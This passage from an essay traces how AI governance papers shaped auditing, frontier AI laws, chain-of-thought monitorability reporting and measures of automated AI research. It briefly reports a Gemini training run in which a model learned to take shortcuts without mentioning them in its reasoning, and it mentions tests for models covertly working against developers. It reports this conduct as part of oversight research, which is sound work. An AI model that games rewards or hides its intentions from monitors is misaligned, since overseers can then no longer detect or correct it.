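To prevent crises between states, the participants proposed hotlines, sharing information about incidents, and publishing descriptions of each model's abilities and risks. They also proposed marks that identify AI-made content, joint exercises in which experts try to make models misbehave, and shared test data. Shoker and colleagues say labs or governments could carry out these measures.

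A frontier lab could easily accept this list. OpenAI had already published a description of GPT-4's risks that March and released some of its testing software. None of the measures limits what a company may build or sell. The authors say it is an advantage that such measures are voluntary, flexible and easy to change or drop. They also note that companies are often willing to share safety research because they can do so without revealing what makes their models perform well.

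Most of this is due to the subject. Confidence-building measures have been modest since the Cold War because rival states will accept them when they will not accept a treaty. Shoker and colleagues also hope the measures can "start small" and grow into formal rules. They say the measures should accompany United Nations negotiations, not replace them, and that the protections on existing models need improvement. A university acting alone might well have produced a similar list.

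OpenAI's influence probably mattered most in the choice of subject. A workshop on how states might misread one another treats governments as the main source of danger and the labs as part of the remedy. A different host could have asked what the labs should stop doing. Because OpenAI's role is stated on the first page, readers can allow for this, and the paper seems to have attracted far less criticism than the one led from GovAI a month earlier.

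### *Frontier AI Regulation* and the charge of self-interest

GovAI is nominally a neutral host, but labs had a larger role in leading *Frontier AI Regulation* than GovAI's name suggests. Three of the six lead authors worked for labs, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe for OpenAI and Joslyn Barnhart for Google DeepMind. The other three were Anderljung of GovAI; Anton Korinek, an economist also affiliated with GovAI; and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

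The author note credits all six with "convening" and with setting the paper's direction. It credits only Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe with writing, so two of the three main writers were OpenAI employees. The note also mentions a workshop, but it was held to discuss an existing draft. Eight of the 24 authors list OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm as an employer or affiliation. A ninth, listed under Harvard, apparently did the work as a contractor for OpenAI.

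Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments regulate "frontier AI models", meaning highly capable general models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They wanted safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to enforce the standards. One option was to require a licence to release such a model, and possibly to develop one.

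Seven weeks earlier, Altman had urged the US Senate to support licences. Critics of the industry saw a familiar pattern of established companies asking for rules that would burden newcomers more than themselves. If a licence cost $5 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a lab that spends $1 billion a year would pay 0.5% of its budget, while a start-up that spends $20 million would pay 25%. The lab might welcome such a rule even if the rule did nothing for safety.

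Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, published the best-known reply within days. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer is, so governments should regulate harmful uses. He also argued that controlling who may develop models would concentrate power in a few companies and the governments close to them. Developers who publish their models had the most to lose, since Anderljung and colleagues treated the spread of powerful models as one of three central problems. Neither Meta, then the largest company to release its models, nor Hugging Face, which distributes such models, had an author on the paper.

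Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They wanted many kinds of participant, not only companies, to help set the standards, and they warned against overregulation and stifling innovation. Their definition would probably have exempted the $20 million start-up, because they suggested initially identifying the relevant models by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would catch smaller firms every year, so how long the exemption lasted would depend on whether regulators raised the threshold. They wrote that the scope should change over time and that their definition was not yet precise enough for a law.

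Some of their proposals would have been unwelcome at any large lab. They recommended protection for whistleblowers, registration and reporting requirements, outside scrutiny of models, and a regulator with the power to identify and punish violations. They also wrote that industry self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, a striking claim for employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish. The paper's non-endorsement note covered both the authors and their employers.

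Another criticism is that the definition left out the products then earning money for the authors' employers. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models on sale in mid-2023 did not yet appear to have the dangerous abilities they had in mind, so the rules would have begun with the next generation. The authors answered that regulators should also deal urgently with the harms of current systems, and that frontier regulation was only one part of a broader policy. Critics who thought present harms were more pressing could reply that nearly all of the paper was about frontier regulation.

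Readers can't tell the authors' motives from the text, since a sincere safety advocate and a calculating incumbent could both have recommended licences. How the work was organised is easier to judge. The companies that would benefit most from the proposal helped choose its direction and write it, while those it threatened most did not, and GovAI's name came first. A draft written by people with no stake in either group and reviewed by lab employees would have answered much of the criticism with little loss of expertise.

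Reviewers from outside the labs saw the paper or discussed its ideas. The authors thank 35 people for feedback, including Howard, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, Karnofsky, and Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy official who had handled the grant that launched CSET. So GovAI's largest funder and the paper's most prominent critic both had a chance to comment. Outsiders know what at least one of these 35 people thought of the result only because Howard wrote his essay.

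## Do these papers change what labs and governments do?

Critics attacked *Frontier AI Regulation* because they expected it to influence the law. It may have done so, and other papers may have changed what labs do, but labs and governments can adopt a recommendation for reasons unrelated to the paper.

The best evidence that a paper had an effect would be a law, official document or company policy that cites it. Testimony from someone who took part in a decision also counts, if they say the paper prompted it. Timing is weaker evidence. A lab that starts publishing test results after a paper recommends it may have planned to do so anyway, so the date helps only if the practice was not already under way. The effect of cross-lab papers is harder to judge, because employees who sign a recommendation may be describing what their company already intends.

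A link is documented if the people or documents involved credit the paper, plausible if the timing and the people fit but another explanation does too, and unsupported if the only evidence is a resemblance.

### Outside auditors

In 2020 Brundage and colleagues recommended that a coalition set up a task force to study how third parties could audit AI systems and who should pay. Six years later, outside assessors had agreements to work inside two frontier labs.

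METR, the nonprofit that tests the labs' models, gained access to the labs in stages. In October 2025 it published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

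OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors a month later:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, testing whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
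- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. For example, Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions limit its conclusions.

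The 2020 report is connected to these arrangements through two of its authors, Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, and Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic. Because of the report's non-endorsement note, they did not necessarily agree with its recommendation on auditing.

The companies and assessors give more recent reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) refers to Amodei's September essay and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the July break-in at Hugging Face. Tests of a finished model could not have caught it because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo also drew many of its principles from auditing in other high-stakes industries, as Brundage and colleagues could have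 done in 2020. A link to their work is plausible, but the break-in and the accord explain the timing much better.

Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for outside evaluation, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators may see. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If a task force had begun working on funding in 2020, it would have had time to make progress.

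### Rules for frontier AI

The term "frontier AI" spread faster than the paper's proposals. Anderljung and colleagues introduced it in July 2023 for "highly capable foundation models" that could be dangerous. The British government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce that spring, and by September it had changed the name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November the governments at Bletchley Park declared that particular risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, meaning "highly capable general-purpose AI models". California later passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

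The wording and dates make this link plausible, and it is among the stronger ones, but officials may instead have picked up the word "frontier" from the companies. The Frontier Model Forum used it in its name within weeks of the paper's publication, and three of the Forum's four founders had staff among the authors. The European Union kept its own term, "general-purpose AI", which Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately avoided because they meant a narrower class of models.

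The paper's two main proposals were that developers report to regulators and meet safety standards. Reporting has made more progress. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* how the two main laws use companies' safety frameworks. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. It also protects whistleblowers at these companies, another of the paper's recommendations.

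Standards are weaker, because SB 53 mainly holds a company to its own promises. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken its promise. Holding companies to such promises falls short of the jointly developed standards that Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

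The paper's link to the EU code is Anderljung, who was a vice-chair in the code's drafting. But the EU was already writing the AI Act when the paper appeared, and the paper mentions the act in a footnote. Europe would almost certainly have had some rules for these models without the paper. In California, the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 and commissioned an expert report that shaped SB 53. Both links are plausible, but lawmakers in both places had closer sources.

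According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, each of which would set up a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. None is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which comes close to the licence that made the 2023 paper so controversial. The proposals clearly resemble the paper, but the year's incidents and the companies' own calls for regulation are enough to explain them, so a link to the paper is unsupported.

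### Reading a model's reasoning

In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and act on them. Labs have since done much of the measuring and published some of the results.

That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests. In some of them, the researchers change something in the model's task, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. The longer a model reasoned, the easier it was to monitor. The researchers also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing. They called this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

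OpenAI then began to include such results in its system cards, the documents labs publish with new models describing their tests and risks. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first to report how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful acts from the model's actions alone, and 85 when it also reads the reasoning, the gain is 25 points.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose. Starting from 21 candidates, they chose five indicators:

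- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the model's design;
- how easily a person can read the reasoning;
- how faithfully it reflects what the model actually computed;
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor;
- how much the monitor gains from the reasoning.

None of the three companies had reported on all five indicators, though at least one had reported on each. The companies also measured the same things in different ways, so readers cannot compare their results. One author scored the candidate indicators, so the choice depended partly on that person's judgement, although about ten outside researchers, some from frontier labs, commented on the highest-scoring ones.

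The paper has a documented link to the work of people who check the labs. Davies and Bearman cite it repeatedly, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to it beside METR's own monitoring experiments. A link to the labs' own work is only plausible. Bowen Baker's team at OpenAI was already experimenting with monitoring before the paper, so the company could well have developed its tests without it.

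The recommendation to act on the results was tested in September 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and released it anyway. Press reports suggested that a new design let the model reason more without writing anything down. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this, so outsiders cannot tell whether it weighed the design choice as carefully as Korbak and colleagues had asked. Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Altman for an explanation. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to keep models' reasoning readable.

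They also see a coordination problem like the one in the two-lab game, and think published results would assure each lab that its rivals, too, are making sacrifices to keep reasoning readable.

Google accidentally demonstrated one of the paper's warnings. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google used this to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The paper could plausibly have influenced that policy, since many of its authors worked for Google DeepMind, but Baker's team had already shown that such penalties can teach a model to hide its intentions.

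### Measuring automated AI research

Toner and colleagues ended their report on the CSET workshop with a list of signs of how far AI had taken over AI research. They found that the EU's code and SB 53 did little to make companies disclose these signs, so outsiders depended on what the companies chose to release. Ten months later, much more information was available.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. OpenAI and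 Anthropic also published their own figures, many of which match CSET's list.

| CSET's indicator | What METR saw at Anthropic | What the labs published |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the tasks that staff hand to AI | | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March |
| Share of improvements for which AI deserves first authorship | | Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February |
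| Gap between internal and released models | Test scores for both | |
| Spending on AI compared with people | Training compute | OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices |
| Hiring patterns | Staffing data | |
| Researchers' impressions | Surveys and interviews | |

The match is close, but it doesn't show that CSET's report influenced METR or the labs, which had their own reasons to collect these data. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists the automation of AI research as part of its main programme, and it came out two months before CSET's report. CSET also marked three indicators as both especially valuable and easy to collect now. One was the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which METR had published a measure of in March 2025, so the influence there probably went from METR to CSET.

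Anthropic needed the data because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", so it must estimate its own speed. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold applies when progress is, or is likely to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. OpenAI had announced in October 2025 that it wanted a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, so its figures measure progress towards a public goal.

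CSET's report reached policymakers and journalists by other routes. The Axios newsletter featured it in January 2026, and Saif Khan, one of the report's authors, co-wrote the 23 recommendations that the Institute for Progress published in August. Khan is a documented link between the report and the recommendations, though the Institute took the *Pacing the Frontier* statement as its starting point.

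Toner and colleagues had warned that new data might not settle the argument, and so far they have been right. METR reported that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. One of CSET's options for policymakers was similar, with the government receiving detailed information and the public a general account. At Anthropic, the detailed information went instead to METR, a nonprofit with no legal power to demand it.

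### The other papers

The 2018 report on malicious use plausibly influenced one decision at OpenAI, which a year later held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The report had recommended that researchers reconsider how openly they publish risky work, and two of its leading authors, Brundage and Clark, were at OpenAI and worked on the release. But people who held these views could have made the same decision without having written the report.

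The effect of Shoker and colleagues' proposals for preventing crises between states is harder to trace. The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, less than a year after the paper came out, but both governments already knew the Cold War examples the workshop drew on. OpenAI described GPT-4's risks before the paper came out, so that practice cannot count as a result of it.

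The papers by the Safe AI Forum and the International Dialogues have mostly influenced other papers. The Beijing red lines led to the Safe AI Forum's workshop, and Toner and colleagues cite both. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress addresses the same danger as the first threshold Clymer and colleagues proposed. Anthropic's measures the speed of progress, while theirs measures how much a lab would lose without its AI agents. A link between the two thresholds is unsupported.

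No known law or company policy credits the Berkeley thresholds, the Columbia agenda or the Singapore lists. This is a slightly unfair test of the last two, because research agendas are meant to change what researchers study.

### A recommendation that went nowhere

Anderljung and colleagues also suggested that developers avoid "large jumps in capabilities between model generations". A model that is far ahead of a lab's last one is harder for the lab and everyone else to predict. They admitted that such practices were at an early stage.

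Neither the EU code nor SB 53 limits the size of a jump. The nearest company practice is OpenAI's "iterative deployment", releasing models in steps so that society can adjust. OpenAI described it in April 2023, three months before the paper, and it covers only the models OpenAI releases. Labs now use their best models internally before release, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's recent acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included.

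Faster progress does not prove that labs are taking larger steps, since they could be taking small steps more often. But no lab is known to have adopted a rule about the size of its steps. Amodei's 2026 proposal to limit the rate of progress is the closest to the recommendation, but he wanted companies to agree on the limits, with government support, whereas Anderljung and colleagues were writing about standards that regulators could enforce.
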